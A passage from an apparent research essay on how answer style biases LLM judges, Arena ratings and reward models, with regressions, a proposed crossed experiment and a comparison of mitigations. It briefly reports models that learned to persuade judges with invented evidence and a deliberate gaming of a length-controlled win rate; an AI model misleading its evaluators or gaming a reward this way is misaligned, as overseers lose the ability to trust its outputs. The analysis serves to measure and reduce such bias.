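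Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, owed part of their high ranks to length and layout. The choice of features to adjust for also affects the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose when the adjustment covered only length, fell when it covered only markdown, and did not move when it covered both.

The site is now called Arena, and according to its *FAQ* it still uses Bradley-Terry ratings with extra features for style. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the style adjustment. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published when the site was called LMArena, describes a version of it that also covers emojis and emotional tone.

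Arena (2025) reports that the coefficients for text looked fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025, but they don't apply to every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects on answers that used web search, so in August 2025 the site went back to unadjusted ratings as the default for search.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier answers came from the same organisation's models. Arena treats both effects as biases and added a term to the regression for each. The second effect may partly reflect better answers. In 2025 Arena found that Gemini models did better late in a conversation when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models, so a model may write better continuations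 of familiar text. The added term removes the advantage whatever its cause, which is reasonable for a ranking but would be a mistake in a study of what sways voters.

### What an answer key adds

Neither regression contains *c*, so a model's strength in Arena's ratings combines correctness with everything else that voters like and the four features don't measure. A model with a high adjusted rank therefore isn't necessarily right more often.

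Leaving out correctness can also distort the style coefficient. Take the judge from the worked case, whose β_s is 0.675, and suppose an analyst without the key records only how often it picks the persuasive answer in discordant pairs:

| Pairs in which the persuasive answer is right | Judge picks the persuasive answer | Style coefficient without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 1.27 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
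| 20% | 42% | −0.32 |

The judge is the same in every row, but the analyst would conclude that it has a strong preference for persuasive style, a weak one or none, depending on the row. Arena's model strengths remove part of this problem by accounting for average differences between models. They can't remove the part that arises when a model's style differs between the questions it gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

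An answer key also lets the analyst count errors. A preference for longer answers may be harmless in open chat, but on a keyed question the regression gives the share of pairs in which that preference led to the wrong option. Some of this could be done with existing human votes. Arena has released 140,000 conversations with length and markdown counts, including some on mathematics. A researcher could select the questions with one definite answer, grade both responses and add *c* to the regression.

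The answer key must be accurate, though. Suppose it is reversed in 5% of the pairs in the worked case, with the persuasive answer right in half of them. The estimates then fall from 1.52 to 1.30 for β_c and from 0.675 to 0.60 for β_s. Random errors in the key therefore make the judge look worse and the effect of style look smaller.

### Where the adjustment fails

A regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be longer and the list count picked up some of the effect of length. The same can happen with features that nobody has measured. The answer for B in the Ilse example has no headers, lists or bold type, so of Arena's four features, only length could reflect its persuasive wording.

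Controlling for more features doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. A count of quotations would predict verdicts well, but quotations are evidence. If persuasive answers also quote the story more often, β_s will include the effect of the quotations, but adjusting for their number would treat good evidence as style. LMSYS raises a similar problem with length. On a reasoning question, a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so the length coefficient may include some of the effect of quality.

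Style can also carry information about correctness. If the persuasive answer is right in 80% of discordant pairs, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1 before the judge reads the content. A judge that chose in proportion to the odds would give style a weight of log 4 (about 1.39). The judge in the worked case gives it only 0.675, so it underuses style on those pairs. Its accuracy is still 86%, compared with 82% if the answers did not differ in style. If the persuasive answer is right half the time, the proper weight is zero and the same 0.675 is entirely bias. A positive β_s shows that the judge responds to style, but whether that is a mistake depends on how well style predicts correctness in the answers being judged, and measuring that also requires an answer key.

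This also means that 82% and 86% measure different things. The adjusted figure better predicts how the judge would do if every model learned to write equally well, but the unadjusted one is better for estimating how many errors the judge makes on the present mix of answers.

Finally, an adjustment can remove a true difference between models. Dubois and colleagues showed this by deliberately gaming the length adjustment. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The model then lost whenever its answers were short and won whenever they were long, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

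Honest models can produce a milder version of this pattern. Suppose a model writes a long answer about Ilse when it has found the promise in the story and a short one when it hasn't. Length and quality then vary together, so a regression on those answers alone can't separate their effects on the judge. Adding *c* helps if the short answers pick the wrong option, but not if both long and short answers pick C and only the long ones give the evidence.

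### Designs that need no adjustment

Experimenters can avoid much of this by choosing pairs in which style hardly differs. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for model judges, pairs a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. Both answers come from the same training and prompt, so their length, layout and tone should be similar. The judge's accuracy is then close to the 82% in the worked case, without any regression.

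However, Zhou and colleagues found that models were right less often when they hedged, so a wrong answer may sound less sure than a right one from the same model. The design also keeps only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. These questions are near the limit of the model's ability, and probably near the limit of similar judges' ability, so judges may be less accurate on them than on ordinary questions. The design measures how well a judge does without help or hindrance from style, but it can't estimate β_s because style doesn't vary.

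The opposite design holds quality equal and lets style vary. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) used it for open-ended questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each judge also had to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs whose scores were 2.5 points or more apart, which excludes judges that look unbiased only because they guess.

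The method's weak point is how it decides that two answers are equal. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, the pairs agreed with experts' groupings 79.8% of the time. A bias toward style shared by the scoring models and the judge would be worse than random error. If the scoring models add half a point for polish, an "equal" pair will match a polished answer with a plainer one that is really half a point better. A judge that adds the same half point will show no preference between them, so the comparison will not detect its bias.

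Yang, Hu and colleagues were studying self-preference, so they also subtracted a baseline meant to remove general preferences for style. An experiment on the effect of style should keep those preferences. Multiple-choice questions make it simpler to equalise correctness, because two answers that choose C are equally correct however a model scores them, though their rationales can still differ in quality.

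Another option is to rewrite both answers in the same style and have the judge choose again. The change in its verdicts estimates the effect of the original wording on those answers. Even if the rewriting works perfectly, the judge's overall accuracy may fall. In the worked case, accuracy would rise from 70% to 82% on pairs where the plain answer was right, but fall from 90% to 82% on pairs where the persuasive answer was right. If persuasive answers were right in 80% of pairs, overall accuracy would fall from 86% to 82%.

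The method depends on the rewriter preserving the content of each answer. In Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing test, the judge rewrote the answers itself and may have changed their content. It would be better to use a model from a family unrelated to the judge's and have people check that each rewritten answer makes the same claims as the original. RM-Bench goes further by writing every answer in several styles, which makes style independent of correctness.

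### A crossed experiment

Extending the same idea to training stages would test most of the style hypothesis in one experiment. The experiment would independently vary whether the answer supports the right option or a wrong one, whether a base or a post-trained model words the rationale, and which training stage the judge comes from.

The experimenter would start with questions whose answer keys people have rechecked, and choose one tempting wrong option for each. Someone would then write a short list of claims for the correct option and another of equal length for the wrong one, checking any quotations against the source. For the Ilse question, the list for C might contain the trial date and the promise to her sister, and the list for B two occasions when she doubts the leader.

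A base model and a post-trained model from the same family would each turn both lists into rationales. Because base models copy the style of examples in the prompt, both models should get the same human-written examples. Checkers who don't know which model wrote each text would reject any text that drops, adds or garbles a claim. If they reject many more texts from the base model, the remaining ones may be unusually polished for a base model, so the rejection rates matter too.

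This gives four texts per question and six pairs to judge. With *s* now equal to 1 for post-trained wording and 0 for base wording, the simple regression makes a prediction for each:

| Pair | Predicted logit of choosing the first answer |
|---|---|
| Right against wrong, both with base wording | β_c |
| Right against wrong, both with post-trained wording | β_c |
| Right with post-trained wording against wrong with base wording | β_c + β_s |
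| Right with base wording against wrong with post-trained wording | β_c − β_s |
| Both right, post-trained against base wording | β_s |
| Both wrong, post-trained against base wording | β_s |

The experimenter doesn't need to list the features of persuasive style, because β_s covers every difference between the two models' wording. The experimenter also assigns the options, so every question yields discordant pairs no matter how accurate the models are.

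Each judge would see every pair in both orders. It would also see the two options without rationales, which shows which one it favours beforehand and by how much. The full regression is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{choose A}) = \beta_p p + \beta_d d + (\beta_c + \beta_{cj}\,j)(c_A - c_B) + (\beta_s + \beta_{sj}\,j)(s_A - s_B)$$

Position *p* is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. *d* is the logit of the judge's initial preference for A's option over B's, and is zero when both answers give the same option. It controls for the question's difficulty and the judge's existing mistaken beliefs. The options stay the same throughout, unlike in the baseline of Roytburg and colleagues. *j* is 0 for a base judge and 1 for a post-trained one, so β_cj and β_sj measure how post-training changes the judge's response to correctness and to style.

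Both terms are needed because post-training can make judges more accurate. With β_s at 0.675, the gap between the two mixed pairs is 20 percentage points when β_c is 1.52 but only about 6 points when β_c is 3. Measured in percentages, a trained judge could therefore look less sensitive to style even if it gives style the same weight as before training. An interaction between style and the size of *d* would show whether style matters mainly when the judge is uncertain.

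With 500 questions, each judge would give 6,000 verdicts on the pairs. If the judges behaved like the one in the worked case, the mixed pairs alone would give β_s to within about ±0.17 for each judge, and the difference between two judges to within about ±0.25. That precision is enough to detect a large effect of training on judges, but not a small one.

If β_s is positive for people and for model judges from every family, post-trained wording persuades readers in general, not only judges that find it familiar. If β_s is near zero and judges still choose wrong options they initially favoured, their errors come from their prior beliefs.

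To test whether the effect comes from preference training, the experimenter would add two checkpoints as writers, one from after supervised fine-tuning and one from after DPO. If it does, β_s should be higher for the DPO checkpoint. If β_s rises only during supervised fine-tuning, that would suggest the effect comes from the example answers used in that stage.

Holding the claims fixed would hide part of post-training's effect if a model has learned to persuade by choosing different points or inventing evidence, as Wen and colleagues' models did. A second version of the experiment could let each model choose its own claims for the assigned option. If post-trained answers won more often in this version, the difference would estimate how much of their persuasiveness comes from content. Models may also write differently when they believe a wrong answer than when they are assigned one, so the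 experimenter would need to collect some unprompted mistakes and check that their wording resembles that of the assigned rationales.

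## Making verdicts depend less on style

An evaluator can reduce the influence of style without measuring it first. The evaluator can change what the judge sees, how it reaches a verdict, which model does the judging, or what the answering model is trained to write. Some of these changes help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, while others only make it accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong.

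### Taking the rationale out

If every answer names an option and the answer key is available, a program can check each chosen letter against the key. The evaluation then needs no judge, and wording has no effect on the score. In the Ilse example, the program would mark the confident paragraph for B wrong and the one-line answer for C right.

Free-text answers must first be checked against a reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models questions without the options and had another model decide whether each response matched the reference. They compared these decisions with human grading on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models, even small ones, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Models that judged responses without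 a reference answer agreed poorly with the graders.

Matching is easier than judging because a model can see that "she had promised to be at her sister's trial" means the same as option C without knowing the story. The evaluator can also extract the final answer first, so that the matcher never reads the argument for it. The method doesn't suit questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is true?" Some responses are also hard to match. For example, "a family obligation" is arguably right about Ilse, but vaguer than the key.

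Without an answer key, the evaluator can still hide the explanation and show the judge only the chosen option. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, this helped most on questions about pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. Judges rejected 50.9% of wrong answers to those questions when they saw no explanation and 30.0% when they saw a plain one. On questions about charts, the figures were 43.8% and 35.6%.

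Hiding the rationale also makes judges reject more right answers, sometimes so many that little is gained. Without explanations, Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest judge, became much stricter but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It rejected 27% of wrong answers with plain explanations and 67% without them, while its rejections of right answers rose from 24% to 61%.

The larger drawback of grading only the chosen option is that nobody checks the reasoning. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It scores 70%, and one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. A model could also choose C for a wrong reason, such as thinking that Ilse is homesick and the trial gives her an excuse. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model reasons well has to keep the rationale, but can grade it separately. The evaluator checks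 the option against the answer key, and the judge assesses only whether the text supports the reasons given. Persuasive wording can still inflate the judge's verdict on the reasons, but it can't change whether the option is marked correct.

A compromise is to show judges the evidence without the prose around it. Khan and colleagues' judges were most accurate when they saw only the debaters' verified quotations. This works for questions about a passage, where software can check quotations against the text. It is less useful for a physics question, where the argument itself is the evidence.

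### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer helps the judge recognise the correct answer, so style affects the verdict less. In the regression from the previous section, this means a larger β_c. The judge in the worked case picked the right answer 90% of the time when that answer was persuasive and 70% when it was plain. If a reference raised β_c from 1.52 to 4 and left β_s, the judge's preference for polish, unchanged, those figures would be 99% and 97%, so the preference would rarely change the verdict.

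This fits the sharp drop in GPT-4's failures in Zheng and colleagues' small mathematics test and the near-perfect verdicts of Datta and Baitalik's judge, which always had a reference.

The quality of the reference answer can matter more than the quality of the judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested judges on questions that included business and finance problems with answers by professionals. The small judge Qwen2.5-7B agreed more with human annotators when given a high-quality reference than the much stronger GPT-4o did with a model-written one.

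A wrong reference can do more harm than none. Suppose a judge always sides with the answer that matches the reference, and falls back on its own opinion only when neither does. Let *a* be the share of references that are right, *s* the share of wrong references that match the wrong answer in the pair, and *u* the judge's accuracy without help. Its accuracy on discordant pairs is then

$$a + (1-a)(1-s)\,u$$

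With *u* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.6, references that are right 90% of the time raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 93%. References that are right 60% of the time raise it only to 71%, and those that are right less than about 58% of the time lower it.

A model that writes its own references could easily fall into that range, because discordant pairs come mostly from questions that models find hard. If the judge answered B to the question about Ilse, its reference will also be B, and it will reject the case for C with more confidence. The reference has to come from someone who knows the answer, and hiring that person is expensive when there is no answer key.

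### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues tested another remedy, which needs no answer key. Their judges first gave an immediate, single-token verdict, then repeated the task, reasoning step by step before the verdict. In a third condition, the judges were models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning by default. The table shows how often (%) a judge picked its own answer on MMLU when that answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

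| Judge | No reasoning | Step by step | Long-reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1 | 41.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.4 | 68.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 40.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4 | 63.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |

The last column is hard to compare with the others because the distilled models are different models and judge their own answers, which also differ. The first two columns use the same models and answers, and between them the harmful rate fell for every judge, by 5 to 23 percentage points. It fell further in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B's rate went from 56.9% to 19.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that tasks that need more reasoning to solve also benefit more when the judge reasons.

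How much step-by-step reasoning helped depended on which rival model had the right answer. When it was GPT-4o, reasoning cut Qwen2.5-32B's harmful rate from 27.2% to 12.0%. When it was the tiny Llama-3.2-1B, the rate fell only from 98.0% to 90.0%. Against that same rival, Qwen2.5-14B stayed at 98.1% and Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose slightly. Reasoning helps a judge when the right answer comes with a good explanation, but it can do little when that answer was a lucky guess or the answer key is wrong.

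On MMLU, the step-by-step verdicts took roughly 110 to 300 tokens each, and the long verdicts took 410 to 510. Every pair needs two verdicts because of the order swap. On the mathematics problems, the long verdicts averaged about 800 to 1,500 tokens.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with their evaluator-quality baseline and found no consistent benefit. Self-preference fell for some judges but seemed to rise for the Qwen models and on MMLU overall.

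The two results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured how often the judge picked its own wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues subtracted from that rate how often it picked other models' wrong answers to the same questions. For Qwen2.5-72B without reasoning, the two rates were 62.0% and 42.7%. If reasoning lowered them to, say, 50% and 25%, the judge would make fewer errors of both kinds, but its self-preference by the second measure would rise from 19 points to 25.

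A plausible reason for this pattern is that a judge that works through the question again will often repeat its original mistake. If it arrives at B again, that result supports rejecting another model's D but also keeping its own B. The falling raw rate matters more to someone who wants fewer wrong verdicts, but the growing gap should concern anyone ranking the judge against its rivals.

Some of the fall in the raw rate may also come from more ties rather than more correct verdicts. Judges in the original test could declare a tie, and the test also counted two contradictory decisive verdicts as a tie. A judge that moved from picking its own wrong answer to a tie would lower its harmful rate without picking the right answer. Chen and colleagues report harmful rates for the reasoning conditions but not accuracy over all discordant pairs, so the size of the gain in accuracy is unknown.

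Reasoning has looked even less effective when the judge grades one answer at a time. In JUPE, six open models gave wrong answers an average rating of 55.5 out of 100 without an explanation, and a plain explanation added 14.1 points. When the judges reasoned first, the explanation added only 11.5 points. But wrong answers with an explanation were still rated higher than before, at 73.4 instead of 69.6, because reasoning had raised the average rating without an explanation to 61.9.

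Hwang and colleagues found that having the judge reason tended to increase the effect of appeals to the grader. They suggest that the judge repeats the persuasive language in its own justification. A judge that sees the rationale while reasoning may mostly restate it.

The natural fix is to have the judge solve the question before it sees any answer. Cai and colleagues tried a light version by adding one sentence that told the judge to determine its own answer before checking the proposed one. Across ten judges, this raised the share of wrong answers rejected from 24.4% to 27.5% when the explanations were persuasive. Gemini 3 Flash's share rose by 6.6 points, with almost no increase in the right answers it rejected, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not improve.

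A sentence in the prompt doesn't stop the judge from seeing the explanation while it solves the question. A stricter version would get the judge's answer in a separate call, without the explanation, and have software compare the two options. The verdict would then depend entirely on the judge's ability to answer the question. The JUPE judges could answer 52% of the questions. On four-option questions, a judge that accurate would reject 48% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones if its mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong options, or 76% of wrong ones if half its mistakes matched the one it was grading. That would catch far more errors than any JUPE judge did on average, but it would be a poor way to grade a strong model. If 84% of the model's answers were right, the verdict would be correct only about 57% of the time.

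### Warning the judge

Hwang and colleagues told their judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. The instruction reduced the effect of some appeals, such as those to consistency and pity, but not others, such as those to the judge's identity or the writer's effort.

This was a weak test either way. It used one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, on one set of mathematics problems, and there was hardly any effect for a warning to remove, since the appeals had raised the average score from 3.57 to at most 3.63 out of 5. Combined appeals would make a harder test, because on the same problems an appeal to consistency together with one to the judge's identity raised the score by 6.3%, to 3.79.

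JUPE is a better comparison because it includes both right and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues added one sentence at a time to the instructions of ten judges reading persuasive explanations. The first two columns of numbers are their averages (%), and the criterion *c* and discriminability *d′* are calculated from them.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *c* | *d′* |
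|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 11.3 | −0.95 | 0.52 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4 | 14.3 | −0.79 | 0.55 |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 | −0.86 | 0.51 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 | −0.93 | 0.53 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 | −0.94 | 0.55 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 | −0.94 | 0.49 |
| *No explanation shown* | 40.2 | 22.5 | −0.50 | 0.51 |

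Both warnings had almost no effect. The request to be conservative had the largest effect, but it worked by moving the threshold about a third of the way back to where it is without an explanation. Discriminability was close to 0.5 in every row.

The 25% gain that Cai and colleagues report from the conservative instruction is relative; the absolute gain is six percentage points. Two Gemma models account for about three quarters of it. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers and from 9.8% to 24.8% for right answers, while its *d′* stayed at 0.64. For InternVL3.5-8B, the same instruction lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by one percentage point.

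A stricter threshold improves accuracy only if enough of the answers are wrong. In JUPE, where slightly more than half were wrong, the conservative instruction raised average accuracy from about 54% to 56%. If 84% of the answers were right and the rejection rates stayed the same, the same instruction would lower accuracy from 78% to 77%. In a pairwise comparison, a stricter threshold should make no difference, because the judge has to choose one of the two answers.

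Some judges changed more than the averages suggest. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 15.7% of wrong answers without these instructions, 25.3% with the persuasion warning, and 31.1% when it summarised the explanation first. The same summary step lowered Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by ten percentage points. An instruction that helps one judge may not help another, so an evaluator needs to test it on a sample of questions with an answer key.

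### Choosing a different judge or format

The differences between judges in JUPE are much larger than the effect of any added sentence. When the explanations were persuasive, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about five times as many wrong answers as InternVL3.5-8B. Replacing a weak judge is therefore likely to help more than rewording its instructions, though a better judge usually costs more to run.

Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well candidate judges answer questions in each subject and assigning the subject to the judge that answers best. Human reviewers can then concentrate on the subjects where that judge is weak.

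The harmful self-preference rate would be a misleading basis for choosing a judge. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest rate, at 30%, but its verdicts on discordant pairs were right only 53% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B had a rate of 73% and the highest accuracy, at 80%. Those accuracies partly reflect how good each model's own answers were, so the best test for a judge that will grade other models is discordant pairs written by other models.

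Another option is a panel of judges, which dilutes any one model's preference for its own answers but doesn't remove a preference that the members share. If three judges each pick the right answer 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If a persuasive wrong answer lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority's accuracy falls to 35%. Even in the first case, voting would help less if the judges made the same mistakes.

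Changing the rating scale made little difference. When Cai and colleagues replaced the four labels with scales of 0–1, 0–3 or 0–10, plain explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 12 to 13 points out of 100, compared with 14 under the labels. Keeping the answer and the explanation in separate fields is a simple precaution, since merging them made explanations more influential.

They also told five of the judges to consider correctness, agreement with the image and the quality of the explanation together. With this instruction, plain explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points instead of 12.8. More than half of that improvement came from the judges rejecting fewer wrong answers when there was no explanation. When there was an explanation, they rejected 35.3% of wrong answers instead of 33.6%, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 100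 answers.

### Changing what training rewards

These measures leave the answers themselves unchanged. A developer can also try to prevent training from making answers misleadingly confident or polished, which would help every later reader, including people who never see the judge's instructions.

Leng and colleagues, who had shown that reward models favour high stated confidence, proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that high confidence raises the reward of a good answer and lowers that of a bad one. The other adjusts the existing reward model's output during reinforcement learning, so that high confidence raises rewards that are above the running average and lowers those below it. In tests with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both methods made stated confidence a better guide to correctness than standard RLHF did, and accuracy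 was similar.

The second method relies on the reward model to identify good answers. If the reward model overrates a polished wrong answer, the adjustment will also reward that answer for being confident. Both methods address confidence stated as a number, so a model could learn to give well-calibrated numbers while its prose sounds as confident as before.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead corrected the preference data by adding training pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature, such as jargon or vagueness, is labeled worse than the one without it. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the reward model's average rate of disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its score on a general benchmark for reward models stayed about the same. The method only covers features that someone has thought to list. It also brings the reward model closer to people's preferences,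 which can differ from the answer key.

Partly reducing the bias at this stage may not be enough, because training amplifies whatever bias remains. In the earlier calculation, training left nearly all answers polished, whether right or wrong. Halving the style weight *b* would still leave about 92% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones polished. Polish would then be some evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than before training, when 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones were polished.

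When training questions have an answer key, the developer can avoid the problem by rewarding correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did for the version of their model that misled judges less. For other questions, the reward still has to come from a judge. One way to make that judge harder to exploit is to add a critic that argues against each answer.

| Method | Needs a key or reference? | What it removes | What it leaves |
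|---|---|---|---|
| Compare options or match free text | Yes | Any effect of the rationale on the score | Right answers reached by bad reasoning; errors in the key |
| Hide the rationale from the judge | No | The rationale's influence | The judge's own mistakes; more right answers rejected |
| Give the judge a reference | Yes | Most of the effect of style, if the reference is right | Errors in the reference |
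| Reason or solve first | No | Some mistakes that the judge can correct | Mistakes that it repeats |
| Warn the judge or ask for caution | No | At best, some readiness to accept | Its limited ability to tell right from wrong |
| Use a more capable judge | Only to choose it | Errors from missing knowledge | Mistakes and tastes that models share |
| Correct the reward for style | No | Part of the reward for known features | Features that nobody listed |
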